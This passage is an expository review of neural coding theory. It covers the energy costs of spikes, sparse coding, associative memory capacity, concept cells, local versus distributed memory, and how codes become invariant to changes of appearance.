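This result is an energy argument against grandmother cells, which people often defend on the grounds that they save energy. But it assumes that the brain could do without the extra neurons. If those neurons have to exist for another reason, such as storing memories, they use the same resting energy whatever code the brain uses. The code that uses the least energy is then the one with the fewest spikes, which is the local one. So whether energy favours a local code depends on whether evolution could have reduced the number of neurons, which we can't determine from an energy budget.

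### What the human cortex can afford

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the rodent figures up to the human cortex, where neurons have longer branches and more synapses. He estimated that a spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times the figure for rats. About half of this goes to the effects on receiving neurons and a third to sending the spike along the axon, the neuron's output fibre.

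Lennie then estimated the average spike rate from how much glucose the cortex consumes. About half of the cortex's energy goes to functions unrelated to signalling, such as transport inside cells, and 38% goes to maintaining resting voltages. That leaves about 13% for the ion movements that spikes cause. Divided among 19 billion neurons, this energy allows each an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to make the energy used per spike as low as he could justify, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about one neuron in 53 to send a strong signal at any moment.

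Electrodes usually record higher rates than this. Attwell and Laughlin's rodent budget uses an average of four spikes per second, the top of the range in the studies they drew on. But as with concept cells, researchers find active neurons more easily than silent ones, so recorded averages are probably too high.

Lennie's calculation requires the brain's total energy supply to stay roughly constant, so that one region can't become very active unless others stay quiet. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports supporting evidence from an analysis by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain performing a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. Individual regions vary more than the total. Lennie cites increases of about 50% in the visual cortex's glucose consumption when people go from darkness to a rich, flickering display.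 He estimates that this would let between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 signal strongly there.

Lennie's figures also put *r* above 100, since a neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy to fire ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as to rest for that time. From Levy and Baxter's analysis, he put the best fraction of active neurons at about 3%, but the cortex has enough energy to sustain this density in only about a tenth of its area at once. The optimum can exceed the energy available because it assumes that the number of neurons can change. At the optimum, a cortex with these energy requirements would use almost four fifths of its signalling energy on spikes. In Lennie's budget, the human cortex uses only about a quarter on spikes and the rest on maintaining resting voltages. The human cortex therefore has far more neurons than a system designed only to maximise bits per unit of energy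 would have, so the extra neurons must have some other benefit that justifies the energy they use.

### Revisions to the budget

Later work lowered the estimate of the energy each spike uses. The 2001 budget used an estimate from the squid giant axon that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium ions. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced it with a measurement from mammalian cortical neurons, only 1.24 times the minimum. The shares of signalling energy in the rodent cortex changed as follows.

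| Use of signalling energy | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and conducting spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Effects on receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Resting voltages | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

The correction changes the predictions less than readers might expect from the table, because the synaptic effects of a spike still use as much energy as before. A rodent spike now uses about as much energy as the cell does in one second at rest, instead of 1.6 seconds. For cells firing 50 times a second, the best fraction of active cells rises from about 4% to between 5% and 6%. The same correction to Lennie's human energy budget would raise the average rate it allows from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, and the best fraction from about 3% to 4%.

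The energy synapses use also depends on how often they release transmitter. Lennie assumed that half of them fail to do so when a spike arrives. Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, argue that these random failures may be part of an energy-efficient design.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide energy use differently, into computation and communication. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. This supports the view that sending signals uses the most energy, but it doesn't give a new value for *r*, because the figures don't separate silent neurons from active ones.

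All these budgets predict that a few percent of neurons should be active if active neurons fire strongly, which agrees well with the 2.5% to 10% found in sensory areas. Concept cells are much sparser. The Jennifer Aniston cell fired about five spikes in 300 milliseconds, which by Lennie's energy estimates gives an *r* of about 35 and a best fraction of about 7%, nearly 30 times the hippocampal average. Lennie's limit on the active fraction would be about 1% at that firing rate. His figure of 0.32%, or one neuron in 312, is much closer to the hippocampal average but applies to cells that fire 50 times a second. The energy supply therefore allows activity as sparse as that in the hippocampus but doesn't require it.

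### Energy does not determine what a cell means

The medial temporal lobe also uses too many cells per concept to fit the theory well. If 2 million cells fire for a picture and convey only which of 20,000 concepts it shows, the code uses about 140,000 active cells per bit. A code that maximised bits per spike would need a tiny fraction of that. The cells probably convey more than identity, and extra copies protect against noise and cell death, but these are reasons to use more energy, which a theory about saving energy can't explain.

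Barlow's principle also predicts that common inputs evoke fewer spikes than rare ones. Concept cells seem to do the opposite, since familiar people evoke more responses than strangers do. However, responses weaken when a picture is repeated, which fits the principle.

More basically, the energy argument determines how many cells fire but not what each one stands for. Balasubramanian and colleagues state that they do not address which information a sensory system should transmit, and the equation for *p* has no term for content. Suppose a brain assigned each of 20,000 photographs its own random set of three neurons out of 100, which is possible because there are 161,700 such sets. Each photograph would activate 3% of the neurons, close to the optimum for *r* = 100. But each neuron would respond to about 600 unrelated photographs, and two photographs of Jennifer Aniston would share no more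 neurons, on average, than a photograph of her and one of the Eiffel Tower.

Shuffling the assignments would change neither the energy used nor the information carried. A code of concept cells with the same activity would therefore be no better on either measure, although it would be far more useful to the rest of the brain. Saving energy could favour invariance indirectly, because conveying who is in a photograph takes fewer bits than conveying the whole photograph. But a brain can make that saving only if it already has some reason to treat the person as important and the lighting as irrelevant.

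## Storing memories: interference between patterns and the count of synapses

The human cortex has far more neurons than it would need just to maximise bits per unit of energy, and the hippocampus keeps a smaller fraction of its neurons active than would be best for that goal. Memory could explain both. A brain stores what it learns in the synapses between neurons, so it needs enough neurons to hold those synapses. And memories that share few active neurons are less likely to corrupt each other.

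### Storing and recalling a pattern

An associative memory is a network that recalls a whole pattern of activity from part of it. It usually learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the synapse between two neurons when both are active at once. For example, a network might have nine neurons, with synapses that are either on or off, and each memory might activate three of the neurons. To store the memory of a dinner, the network turns on the synapses between neurons 1, 2 and 3. Later, a reminder activates only neurons 1 and 2, so neuron 3 receives two inputs. If two are enough to make it fire, the network completes the memory.

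Suppose the network now stores two more memories, one in neurons 1, 4 and 7 and the other in neurons 2, 5 and 7. The same reminder now also sends two inputs to neuron 7, one from neuron 1 and one from neuron 2, so neuron 7 fires although it isn't part of the dinner memory. Theorists call this crosstalk. Each new memory shares only one neuron with the dinner memory, so crosstalk can build up from small overlaps between memories.

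David Willshaw and his colleagues proposed a memory with on-off synapses in 1969. Sacouto and Wichert (2023) work through its capacity calculation in *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*. The network links input patterns to output patterns, each with *M* active neurons out of *N*. Storing one pair turns on a given synapse with probability (M/N)², so after *L* pairs the synapse is still off with probability (1 − M²/N²)^L. An output neuron that should stay silent fires only if its synapses from all *M* active inputs are on. The network counts as full when an average of one output neuron fires by mistake per recall.

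With 1,024 neurons on each side, the network can store about 280 pairs of patterns if each pattern has 100 active neurons, and about 7,300 if each has ten. Ten is close to the best number, which is roughly log2 of the number of neurons on each side. The sparser patterns also store more information per synapse, 0.54 bits instead of 0.13. In very large networks, sparse patterns approach 0.69 bits per synapse, which is high given that each synapse can hold at most one bit.

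Sparse patterns have this advantage partly because firing rates can't be negative. If neurons' output is proportional to their input, two patterns stored with Hebb's rule don't interfere when the products of their firing rates, neuron by neuron, add up to zero. No product can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the two patterns have no active neurons in common. If each pattern activates a fraction *a* of the neurons, at most 1/*a* patterns can meet this condition, which is 50 patterns if *a* is 2%.

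Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, showed that this limit disappears if learning also weakens synapses whose input neurons are firing below their average rate. This weakening makes cancellation possible again, so the network can store up to as many patterns as there are inputs, at any level of sparseness. But real neurons have thresholds, and for such neurons Rolls and Treves found that sparse patterns increased capacity under every learning rule they considered.

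### How many memories fit

Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, calculated the capacity of networks that more closely resemble CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose neurons connect extensively to each other. Their neurons have graded firing rates, and each connects to only some of the others. Rolls (2017), in *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system*, gives the result in this form:

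maximum number of patterns ≈ k × C / (a × ln(1/a))

Here *C* is the number of synapses each neuron receives from other neurons in the network, *a* is the population sparseness, and *k* is a factor of about 0.2 to 0.3 that depends on details such as the distribution of firing rates.

A simpler version with on-off neurons shows where the formula comes from. During recall, about *aC* of a neuron's inputs are active, so neurons in the pattern receive more input than the others by an amount proportional to *aC*. The other *p* stored patterns add noise, which is typically proportional to √(pCa³) if the learning rule subtracts average activity. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to √(C/(pa)), so halving *a* allows twice as many patterns for the same quality of recall. The logarithm makes the gain somewhat smaller, because a sparser pattern has more silent neurons for each active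 one, and the network has to keep nearly all of them from firing by mistake.

In the rat, each CA3 neuron receives about 12,000 synapses from other CA3 neurons. Rolls calculates that the network could store about 36,000 patterns at a sparseness of 2%, which implies a *k* of about 0.235. The table uses the same *k* for two other values of *a*. The third column gives the entropy of an on-off neuron that is active with probability *a*, and the last column is this entropy times the number of patterns, divided by *C*.

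| Population sparseness (*a*) | Patterns stored | Bits per neuron in each pattern | Stored bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 36,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 0.25% | 188,000 | 0.025 | 0.40 |

Going from 10% to 0.25% multiplies the number of memories by 15, but each memory then contains so much less information that the total falls slightly. Treves and Rolls found the same pattern in the information that the network can actually retrieve, which is lower than the information stored because recall is imperfect. They put it at around 0.2 bits per synapse, or about 1.4 billion bits for the rat's CA3, and it depends only weakly on sparseness. So in these networks sparse coding divides a nearly fixed amount of storage into a larger number of smaller memories. (Willshaw's network is different because dense patterns use its on-off synapses so badly.)

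Even a sparse pattern can hold a lot of information. Rolls puts the number of CA3 neurons in the rat at about 300,000, so a pattern with 0.25% of them active would contain about 7,600 bits, while choosing one of 20,000 concepts takes only 14.3 bits. Storing more memories with less information in each would help an animal that has to remember many separate events, but not one that needs to remember a few scenes in great detail.

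The capacity argument favours sparser activity than the energy argument does. Energy efficiency peaked with about 7% of neurons active for cells that fire like the Jennifer Aniston cell, whereas the number of memories given by the capacity formula keeps growing as *a* falls. But the formula assumes that *aC*, the number of active inputs to each neuron, is large. *aC* is 240 at a sparseness of 2% but only 30 at 0.25%, so the last row of the table is less reliable than the others.

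The formula also leaves out some drawbacks. Rolls and Treves point out that if a single neuron represents each input, an associative network can no longer complete partial patterns, tolerate noise or keep working after losing a few cells. They therefore expected the brain to use codes that are sparse but still distributed.

It's also unclear which value of *a* applies to people. Treves and Rolls measure sparseness from graded firing rates, without a threshold. By that kind of measure, Waydo's human recordings gave 16.6% even after he subtracted background firing, far higher than his threshold counts. With the rat's 12,000 synapses, a sparseness of 16.6% gives a capacity of only about 9,500 patterns. The lower values of *a* apply if the weak responses that a threshold excludes are noise. But if those responses are part of what the brain stores, human memory gains much less from sparse coding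 than the threshold counts suggest.

### Keeping similar memories apart

The capacity formula assumes that stored patterns are random, so that any two overlap only by chance, but real experiences are often similar. Two dinners in the same kitchen produce much the same sensory activity, and storing both patterns unchanged would cause heavy crosstalk. Sacouto and Wichert had this problem when they tried to store images in Willshaw's network. With one neuron per pixel, many neurons fired far too often and others hardly ever. They had to recode the images first, using groups of neurons that compete until only one in each group fires. The recoded images then worked almost as well as random patterns.

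Rolls argues that the hippocampus does something similar in the dentate gyrus, which supplies part of CA3's input. The rat has about a million granule cells there, and competition keeps most of them silent. Each CA3 cell receives only about 46 connections from granule cells, but these are probably strong.

Because these connections are so few, they make the patterns in CA3 more distinct, an effect neuroscientists call pattern separation. Suppose two dinners activate sets of granule cells that overlap by half, and a CA3 cell fires when three of its granule inputs are active. If three inputs made it fire at the first dinner, the chance that all three are active again at the second is one in eight. Other granule inputs could make the cell fire instead, but it has few and most are silent. The two dinners therefore share a smaller fraction of active cells in CA3 than in the dentate gyrus.

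Separation helps storage but would interfere with recall, because a partial reminder could activate a new pattern when it should restore the old one. This is one reason to think that CA3 needs two kinds of input. Treves and Rolls (1992) reach that conclusion in *Computational Constraints Suggest the Need for Two Distinct Input Systems*. In the theory Rolls describes, the granule cells set up a new pattern during learning. Reminders arrive by a direct route from the entorhinal cortex, which makes about 4,000 weaker connections with each CA3 cell. The connections between CA3 cells then complete the pattern.

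Experiments on rodents partly support this account. In one that Rolls describes, rats learned in a single trial to match two flavours of food with two places. The researchers blocked NMDA receptors in the hippocampus, which synapses there need to strengthen. This impaired memory when done before learning but not before recall, as expected if Hebbian changes store the memory. Other studies found that rodents need these receptors in CA3 to find a place from only a few of the usual landmarks. But rats with damage to CA3 could still find a familiar platform in a pool of water, so the network seems to matter mainly for fast learning and for recall from incomplete reminders.

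Pattern separation doesn't obviously fit with concept cells. Memory for events should keep two meetings with the same person separate, whereas a concept cell fires for that person every time. Rolls proposes that the Jennifer Aniston cell represents general knowledge built up over many experiences, and that such cells probably form in the cortex and send their output to the hippocampus. If so, the need to avoid crosstalk in CA3 could explain why activity there is sparse, but the selectivity of concept cells would come from processing in the cortex.

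### Why related concepts share cells

Overlap can also be useful. If seeing a friend reminds you of the town you visited together, the cells for the friend must somehow activate the cells for the town, which they could do if the two groups shared some cells. In *When shared concept cells support associations*, Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021) asked how much overlap this requires, and how much makes the two concepts impossible to tell apart.

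In recordings, the cells for two associated concepts overlapped by about 4–5%, compared with less than 1% for two arbitrary concepts. If each concept activates a random 0.23% of cells, two concepts would overlap by 0.23% by chance. Roughly 2.3 million cells respond to each concept, so two associated concepts would share around 100,000 cells and two unrelated ones about 5,000.

Gastaldi and colleagues modelled a network in which each concept activates 0.2% of the neurons, which then keep each other firing. When the researchers activated one of two concepts, the other stayed silent as long as the two shared no more than 22% of their cells. With more overlap, the second concept always became active too, so the network could no longer recall either one alone.

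The maximum overlap depends mainly on the neurons' threshold. A cell that belongs only to the second concept gets its input from the shared cells, so its input rises in proportion to the overlap. In the model, the threshold was a quarter of the input a cell gets when its whole group is active, which limits the overlap to about 25%. The actual maximum is a little lower because the neurons respond gradually around the threshold. With neuron properties measured in macaque visual cortex, the maximum was 34%. Nobody has measured the corresponding properties in the human hippocampus.

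This version of the model had no minimum overlap, so any two unrelated concepts could stay active together even if they overlapped only by chance, which seems unrealistic. To correct this, Gastaldi and colleagues added inhibition that grows with the total number of active neurons. Two groups of cells evoke more inhibition than one, but less if they share neurons, so groups that overlap enough can both keep firing. With the strength of inhibition they chose, joint recall required an overlap of at least 5%, and the maximum overlap rose to 50%.

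| | Overlap between two concepts |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.23% |
| Recorded, arbitrary concepts | under 1% |
| Recorded, associated concepts | 4–5% |
| Minimum for joint recall, with inhibition | 5% |
| Maximum for separate recall, without inhibition | 22% |
| Maximum for separate recall, with inhibition | 50% |

The recorded overlaps are far below both maximums, so associated concepts should be unlikely to merge. The overlaps are also close to the minimum, but this is weak evidence for the model because the minimum depends on the strength of inhibition and falls to the chance level when inhibition is weaker.

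The model can also move from one concept to another, as people do when they recall a list of words. Gastaldi and colleagues made the inhibition rise and fall, like the natural rhythms of the hippocampus, and made neurons less responsive as they fired. The network then moved between concepts, but only if they shared more neurons than they would by chance. Chance overlaps were enough in earlier models because each memory activated 10% of the neurons. The main simulations used an overlap of 20%, but the team reports that chains are also possible at 4–5% with some neuron settings.

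The team also tested how the brain might assign neurons to groups of associated concepts. They compared three methods that each gave a concept 200 out of 100,000 neurons and made any two concepts in a group share eight of them. Two of the methods were hierarchical and derived all the concepts in a group from one parent pattern. Only the third, which had no hierarchy, matched the number of concepts that each of 4,066 recorded neurons responded to. Some of those neurons responded to ten or more concepts.

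These results suggest a use for cells that respond to several related concepts, such as the one that fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. In a strict grandmother cell code, concepts share no cells, so an association between two concepts would have to depend on synapses from one concept's cells to the other's. The model doesn't rule this out, because its synapses depend only on which cells belong to which concept, which leaves overlap as the only possible link between concepts. Gastaldi and colleagues also calculate that the network could store far fewer concepts if they all overlapped with each other by more than chance, so the brain would have to limit sharing to related concepts.

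### Counting synapses instead of code words

Collins and Jin argue that the usual objection to the opposite extreme, in which every memory has its own cells, confuses representing a stimulus with remembering it. The objection is that separate cells waste neurons, because a dense code can represent far more things with the same number.

They agree that a local code can't represent incoming stimuli. The input to a memory system must be able to describe any face a person might meet, including strangers' faces. Recordings they cite suggest that hippocampal neurons carry about 0.3 bits each, so 300 neurons could carry around 100 bits and distinguish about 10^30 faces, too many for any brain to have a separate cell for each.

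Remembering is different because it uses synapses. Suppose a person has *R* memories, each linking *A* bits of information, such as an individual's face, name and whatever else the person knows about them. The memories contain *R* × *A* bits in total. Other researchers had estimated a raw capacity of 5 to 10 bits per synapse from the number of strengths a synapse can have and the number of ways neurons can be wired together. Collins and Jin divide this by ten to allow for redundancy, which leaves roughly one bit. The memories therefore need about *R* × *A* synapses, whatever code the brain uses.

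At one bit per synapse, storing 5,000 memories of 10,000 bits each takes 50 million synapses. A neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so the brain needs about 5,000 neurons to hold these memories, or one neuron per memory. It could therefore use a separate neuron for each memory without increasing the number of neurons it needs by more than a constant factor. A dense code could distinguish 5,000 memories with only 13 neurons, but the synapses of those neurons could store only about 130,000 of the 50 million bits.

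Collins and Jin answer several objections to this argument, including that a group of neurons in the visual cortex already produces a different pattern for every face, without needing a synapse for each bit. They reply that these patterns only describe the current image. Remembering someone means responding differently to that person, for example by crossing the street and using the right name, so the brain has to store the link between the face and the response.

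If a person knows eight faces, three bits can specify which one is present, provided the face is certain to be one of the eight. Collins and Jin argue that if the input describes faces with 100 bits, the memory needs the other 97 to recognise that a face is new.

Another objection is that the brain could save space by storing a feature just once when many faces share it. Take three properties of hair (length, colour and curl) with eight possible values each. If they vary independently, describing someone's hair takes at least nine bits. If each property determines the other two, three bits are enough. Collins and Jin reply that the calculation already accounts for this, because *A* counts only the bits that remain after the best possible compression. They are right, but this also means that *A* could be much smaller than the apparent richness of a memory suggests.

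### Two model networks

Collins and Jin compare two networks that store descriptions of people and must recall a full description from part of one. Each description has 50 properties, such as the person's name, with 20 possible values each, so it contains 50 × log2(20) ≈ 216 bits. Each possible value has its own neuron, so there are 1,000 of these neurons, and 50 of them are active for any person, a sparseness of 5%.

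John Hopfield's 2006 network has no other neurons. On-off synapses connect every neuron to every other, and a Hebbian rule sets them. The network has almost a million synapses, so by Collins and Jin's calculation it could hold at most about 4,500 descriptions. In Hopfield's simulations, performance got noticeably worse at about 250 descriptions, because different memories use many of the same synapses.

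Eric Baum, John Moody and Frank Wilczek proposed the other network in 1988. It adds a layer of memory cells, one for each person. To store a description, an unused memory cell strengthens its connections to and from the 50 active neurons, then becomes much less able to change. During recall, each memory cell adds up the input from its 50 neurons. Its own person's full description activates all 50, and a quarter of that description activates 12 or 13. An unrelated description activates 2.5 on average, because each active neuron has a 5% chance of matching. If the threshold is ten, an unrelated person will activate a given memory cell only about one time in 6,000. The right cell fires when it receives enough of the description, then activates the rest of its neurons.

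Each memory cell needs 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing synapses, so 500 memory cells use the same number of synapses as Hopfield's network.

| | Hopfield | Baum, Moody and Wilczek |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Synapses | about 1 million | 1 million |
| Memories | about 250 | 500 |
| Stored bits per synapse | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The second network has 50% more neurons and stores twice as many memories. It also completes partial patterns. Collins and Jin point out that this ability, often described as an advantage of distributed memories, comes from the sparse input patterns, which make accidental matches rare. The network uses both kinds of code, with distributed inputs and local memory cells. Its inputs already represent meaningful properties such as names, so the memory cells don't have to identify the person in a photograph.

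But the comparison doesn't show that local codes store memories better in general. Collins and Jin say the local network uses only twice the minimum number of synapses, which would be true if each memory contained 1,000 bits. With 216 bits per memory, the network uses about nine synapses per bit, and its 500 memories are only a ninth of the 4,500 they calculate as the limit. Hopfield's network is also a weak example of distributed storage. The calculation for Willshaw's network implies that a million on-off synapses could store about 570 distributed patterns of this kind if the reminder contained half of each pattern and one neuron fired by mistake. That is slightly more than the local network holds, and Willshaw's network doesn't need the extra neurons.

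Distributed and local memories also behave differently when they are full. Rolls notes that overloading a distributed memory can destroy much of what it contains, so the hippocampus needs some way of forgetting, and he suggests that it may hold events for only days, weeks or months. In a local memory, new memories hardly disturb old ones, but the network has to find an unused cell for each. Collins and Jin suggest that new neurons in the adult dentate gyrus could supply these cells, though they admit that too few may form. They also suggest that the memory units could be parts of a neuron's branches instead of whole neurons. The neuron would then respond to several memories and no longer look like a grandmother cell.

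Anatomy doesn't settle the matter either. A local memory needs many more memory cells than input cells. Collins and Jin see a possible sign of this in how few granule cells connect to each CA3 cell, and suggest that the granule cells could be the memory cells. Rolls instead explains the same connections as a way to separate distributed patterns.

### How much a memory has to contain

The argument that local codes waste nothing depends on each memory containing about as many bits as a neuron has synapses. For 5,000 memories, the numbers change with *A* as follows.

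| Bits per memory (*A*) | Neurons needed to hold the synapses | Memory cells in a local code |
|---|---|---|
| 216 | 108 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

For the 216-bit memories in the two model networks, the local code needs 46 times as many cells as are needed to supply the synapses. Collins and Jin accept that the brain could save neurons with memories this small by letting each cell take part in several memories. But a 100,000-bit memory fills the synapses of ten neurons, and using one of them as the memory cell requires no extra neurons.

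Nobody knows how many bits a typical human memory contains. Collins and Jin note that a simple line drawing is often enough to identify a face, so recognition alone may need few bits. They expect most of the information to be in what someone knows about the individual, which they compare to a biography. This makes their argument more plausible for a grandmother than for an actress a patient has seen in a few films. Their argument also assumes that the biography belongs to a single memory. If the brain stores "lives in Paris" once and links it to everyone who lives there, each person's memory needs only the link, and *A* is smaller.

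A local code also needs several cells for each memory, because neurons die. Collins and Jin propose keeping these cells in different places. Their allowance of one bit per synapse already includes some redundancy, but spare capacity in a cell's synapses doesn't help if the whole cell dies.

Their own figures suggest about 80 cells per memory, if one region of the human hippocampus has 10 million neurons and most are silent cells that represent something. If the 80 cells are identical copies, together they store only 10,000 bits, although their synapses could hold 800,000. If each cell stores a different part of the memory, no space is wasted, but the death of a cell destroys the part it held. A distributed memory also needs redundancy, but each of its neurons contributes to many memories, so losing one weakens all of them slightly without destroying any.

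Attwell and Laughlin's energy argument against grandmother cells also depends on the number of bits per memory. The argument fails if memories contain so much information that the brain needs the additional neurons anyway to hold its synapses. If each memory contains only a few hundred bits, the argument still applies, because most of the neurons in a local code are then needed only for the code itself.

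## Why a code should ignore changes of appearance

Theorists have offered two explanations for why a cell fires for every photograph of Jennifer Aniston. A person's identity takes far fewer bits to convey than an image does, and a code that ignores appearance lets the brain learn a new concept from fewer examples. Saving spikes and protecting memories are reasons for a code to be sparse, but they don't explain invariance, because a code can have either property without the other.

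### Keeping only what matters

Naming one of 100,000 equally common concepts takes log2(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition networks, takes about 1.2 million bits. Even compressed a hundredfold, the image would still take about 700 times as many bits as the name.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used a second variable to determine which of the image's bits matter. If X is the image, Y is the person in it and T is the code, the best code minimises:

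cost = I(T; X) − β × I(T; Y)

I(T; X) is the mutual information between the code and the image, the number of bits that each gives about the other. The first term penalises all information the code retains about the image, and the second rewards information about the person. The weight β sets how much each bit about the person counts.

Take 32 equally likely photographs, eight of each of four people. Specifying the photograph takes five bits, two of which identify the person.

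| What the code specifies | Bits about the image | Bits about the person | Cost if β = 2 | Bits about which of the eight photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact photograph | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The person | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Which of two pairs the person belongs to | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code for the person is best whenever β is above 1, and the code that specifies nothing is best when β is below 1.

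Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that this connection between compression and invariance is general. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the image but gives no information about the person, such as the choice among the eight photographs. A code that retains everything the image reveals about the person carries at most I(T; X) − I(X; Y) bits of information about any nuisance. This bound is 5 − 2 = 3 bits for the first code in the table and zero for the second. If the image determines who the person is, a code that identifies the person is invariant to all nuisances exactly when it retains as little information about the image as possible.

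They also suggest that the pressure to compress could come from a noisy or narrow connection between layers of a network. If the connection limits how much information one layer passes to the next, and the next layer can still identify the person, that next layer has to carry less information about nuisances. But the objective doesn't determine which variable, Y, the code should preserve. Tishby and colleagues point out that for a recording of speech, Y could be the words or the speaker, and each choice gives a different code.

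The objective also doesn't determine what single units do. Achille and Soatto note that any one-to-one recoding leaves all these quantities unchanged. Four concept cells, one for each person, carry two bits about identity and none about the photograph. Two units with the patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11 carry the same information, although each unit fires for two people. They propose choosing among such codes by making the units as statistically independent as possible. In this example, that would favour the two shared units, which are completely independent, over the concept cells, which are dependent because only one fires at a time.

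### Learning from fewer examples

If a code is the same for every view of an object, one labelled view is enough to learn the object's name. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with computer-generated images of cars and airplanes. A classifier compared each new image's pixels with those of its training images and chose the class of the closest match. When all the images had the same viewpoint, lighting, position and scale, one training image per class was enough for good performance.

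They also calculated how many fewer examples a classifier needs when the code ignores position. Suppose an image *p* pixels wide and high can appear anywhere in a window *r* times as wide and high. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, needs examples in proportion to the number of dimensions its inputs vary along. The raw window has r²p² such dimensions, but a code that ignores position has only p². For a 20-by-20 image in a 100-by-100 window, the invariant code reduces the number of examples needed from on the order of 10,000 to on the order of 400, a factor of 25.

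This result covers only position and only linear classifiers. For viewpoint, lighting and facial expression, the saving is a conjecture that the car and airplane images support. The calculation also counts only labelled examples. A brain has to learn from experience how the appearance of objects changes as they move and turn. But this experience needs no labels, and the brain can reuse what it learns for every later concept.

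### Pooling over the versions of a template

Anselmi and colleagues also proposed a way to compute an invariant code. Their theory extends Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, in which complex cells respond to a line at a range of positions, apparently by combining simple cells that each respond to it at one position. In the theory, a group of simple cells stores a template (any image the system has seen before), with each cell storing it at a different position. Complex cells then pool the group's responses.

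Suppose an image is a ring of four pixels, and the template is (2, 1, 0, 0). Each simple cell multiplies the image by its version of the template, pixel by pixel, and adds the products.

| Stored version of the template | Image (1, 3, 0, 0) | Same image shifted, (0, 1, 3, 0) | Different image (3, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
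| (1, 0, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean response | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest response | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Shifting the image changes which cell gives which response, but the set of responses stays the same, because comparing a shifted image with a template gives the same result as comparing the original image with the template shifted the other way. The stored versions of the template therefore cover every position of a new image, even one the system has seen only once.

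A code must also be selective, since a cell that always gave the same response would be perfectly invariant but couldn't distinguish anything. In *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception*, Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008) give the example of a viewer of the film *Heat*, who has to recognise Robert De Niro throughout without confusing him with Al Pacino. In the table, the mean response is invariant but doesn't distinguish the two images, while the largest response does. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) explains that pooling over all the versions directly gives invariance, but proving that the code still distinguishes different images takes a separate argument based on probability. With enough templates, the full distributions of responses distinguish them. The number of templates that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of the number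 of images, so going from a thousand images to a million at most doubles it.

Pooling gives exact invariance to shifts, changes of scale and rotations within the plane of the image. When a head turns to the side, parts that were hidden appear, and the template's changes no longer match the image's changes exactly. Anselmi and colleagues show that pooling can still give approximate invariance if the templates resemble the object, so a system that has watched some faces turn can recognise a new face from another angle. They therefore expect general templates at early stages of vision and specialised ones, such as faces, at later stages.

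Anselmi and colleagues also derive a kind of sparseness from invariance. A complex cell pools over a limited range of positions, so when an image moves, some versions of the template that match it may leave the range. The pooled response stays exactly the same only if the template doesn't match the image at all outside that range. They see this condition as a reason for sparse coding in sensory cortex. But it limits how many versions of one template match an image, not how many people a cell responds to. The resulting code is a long list of pooled responses, none of which has to be specific to one individual.

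### Few-shot learning without selective cells

A brain can also learn quickly without full invariance. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) ask what a population of neurons needs for a single downstream neuron to learn a new concept from a few examples. They treat the population's response to each image as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the responses to images of one concept form a cloud. To learn two concepts, *a* and *b*, the downstream neuron averages the responses to the examples of each into a prototype. It then assigns a new image to the concept with the nearer prototype.

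If there are *m* examples of each concept, the probability of misclassifying a new image of *a* is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b² / R_a² − 1) / m] / √(1 / (D m) + O_b / m + O_a)

*S* is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the squared size of cloud *a*. It is large when the code is nearly invariant, because images of the same concept then evoke similar activity. R_a and R_b are the sizes of the clouds. If *a* is the larger cloud, the second term is negative and images of *a* are misclassified more often. For example, when the method had to distinguish two flowers after seeing one image of each, it correctly classified 87% of images of the prairie gentian but only 44% of images of the plumbago.

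*D* is the effective number of dimensions along which cloud *a* varies. O_a and O_b measure how much each cloud spreads along the line between the centres, where variation is most likely to cause confusion. More examples reduce every source of error except O_a, which comes from variation in the new images.

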